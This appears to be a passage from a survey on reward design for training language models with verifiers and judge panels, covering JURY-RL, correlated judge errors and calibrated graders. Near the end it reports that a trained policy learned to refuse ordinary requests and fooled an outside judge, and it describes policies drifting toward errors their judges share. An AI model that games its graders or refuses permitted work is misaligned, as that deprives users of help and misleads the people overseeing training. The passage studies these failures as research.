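Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the rule in the table that gives wrong answers partial credit. Their judge estimates the probability that each step contains the first error, and a wrong answer earns half the expected share of steps before that error. If the judge thinks the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 8 with probability 0.6 and in step 3 with probability 0.4, the expected share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the reward is 0.25. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one. After the policy trained on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.7%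 with this reward and 75.3% with the answer key alone. Agnihotri and Kapoor treat differences of one or two points as unresolved, so this isn't good evidence that the step credit helped.

Both methods use step scores to get a reward signal from failed attempts, and use the answer checker's result everywhere else. Neither penalizes a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed steps.

### Requiring a proof of the majority answer

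When there is no reference answer, a policy can supply one by majority vote, but training on the vote reinforces popular mistakes. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, add a formal check:

1. The policy writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A pipeline translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean and tries to prove it.
3. If the proof succeeds, solutions with the candidate answer earn 1 and the others 0.
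4. If it fails, the candidate gets a small penalty, and the other answers earn rewards according to how common they are among themselves.

Only one answer per problem needs a proof, which keeps the cost down. The last step matters because a failed proof may mean only that the translation or the search failed. The table compares what to do in that case, using average scores on nine tests of mathematics, code and general ability:

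| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Majority vote, no proof | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Language-model judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
| Proof, or else majority vote | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Proof, or else no reward | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Proof, or else the rule in step 4 (JURY-RL) | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |

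JURY-RL roughly matched training on reference answers. Falling back on the majority vote when the proof check failed to support it did worse than using no proofs at all. That fallback selects for popular wrong answers.

The rule in step 4 promotes some answers without evidence, although it worked better on average than giving no reward. Suppose five solutions answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, and the proof of 12 fails. With the published settings, each 12 gets an advantage of about −0.03, each 15 gets +1.20 and the 9 gets −2.26. The policy therefore learns to prefer 15, which has no proof either, and training suppresses 9 even if it is correct.

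When the pipeline accepted an answer, the answer was correct 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the language-model judge. The pipeline accepted some wrong answers because the translation into Lean can go wrong. It also rejected more of the correct answers, accepting 88.0% of them against the judge's 96.1%. The proof supports only the answer, so a solution that reached it through an invalid step still earns full reward.

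### Panels of judges

Many tasks allow neither an answer check nor a proof, and developers may then ask several judges to vote. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges fall short of independence. If the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges is $\bar\phi$, the panel carries as much information as

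$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

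| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge's "error" may be a reasonable minority view. That can't explain the RewardBench result, where the labels are fixed. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike (1.94 effective votes instead of 2.18). Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, because the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily hardly helped.

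A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each of them. Judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a different model added more than a different prompt. Picking the best single judge also requires labelled data, which a developer may not have.

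### Disagreement as a reason not to reward

Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the rest. A split vote therefore helps identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong, even when the majority verdict is no better than the best judge's. A developer can exclude the disputed responses from training.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues combined two judges that score medical answers from 1 to 5 against a rubric. If the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, the response gets its group's average reward, which makes its advantage zero. They also weighted each judge by its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the five ratings. Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5, while the other puts 50% on 1 and 50% on 5. The plain average of their expected ratings is 3.55, but the weighted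 average is 3.90 because the second judge's lower confidence gives it less weight.

| Reward | Judges | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | One | 33.9% |
| Plain average | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.7% |
| Plain average, disputed responses dropped | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.7% |
| Weighted by confidence | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini | 33.0% |
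| Weighted by confidence, disputed responses dropped | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini | 36.4% |

Plain averaging did worse than the best single judge, in line with Kohli's results. Dropping about 5% of responses then raised the score by 4 points. The method requires a second judge call for every rollout. GPT-4o mini graded the HealthBench responses and also helped train the top-scoring policy, which may have inflated the result. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, the best ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%.

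### Judges that report a probability

A grader's confidence is useful as a weight only if it matches the grader's accuracy. Agnihotri and Kapoor built a judge for this purpose from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct, without writing an assessment. They ask the judge each question twice, reversing the order of the options, then average the two probabilities and adjust the average using two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions. The adjusted probability is the reward, so about 80% of solutions that earn a reward of 0.8 should be right.

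With this reward, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH-500, compared with 76.9% when trained with the answer key and 72.9% with random rewards. On the policy's own solutions, the judge's stated probabilities were off by 0.07 on average, half the error of the same Qwen model read in the usual way. But on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. Training on those problems with the judge alone gave 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether calibration would hold with a policy as strong as the judge.

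Calibrated scores are easier to combine because they share a scale, but calibration doesn't make judges independent. Suppose half of a policy's solutions are right, and two calibrated judges each give the same solution an 80% chance of being right. If the judges err independently, the combined probability is 94%. If the second judge always repeats the first, it is still 80%. A developer who knows only that each judge is calibrated can't tell which figure to use.

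### When disagreement is informative

Agreement and disagreement carry information only if the graders fail on different solutions. Take two graders that are each wrong about 10% of solutions:

| Correlation between their errors | They disagree on | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 10.0% |

As graders make more similar errors, they disagree less often, and their agreement becomes weaker evidence that a grade is correct. A developer might be reassured to see them disagree on only 3.6% of solutions, even though their agreement would then be hardly more reliable than one grader alone.

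Disagreement also doesn't show which grader is right. If the two have equal error rates, each is right in half of the disputes. A cascade can always settle disputes in the same direction only because rules reject too many correct answers and models accept too many wrong ones.

Training makes the problem worse by moving the policy towards mistakes that the judges share. If a solution fools only one judge, the other may reject it and block the reward, but a solution that fools both earns full reward and becomes more common. For example, the Llama policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests also fooled GPT-4.1, an outside judge. Correlations measured on ordinary solutions can therefore make two judges look more independent than they will be later in training.

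A developer can check whether two graders' errors are independent by using a small set of human-labelled solutions from the current policy. If each grader is wrong on 10% of the solutions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 5%, each grader will miss half of the other's mistakes.
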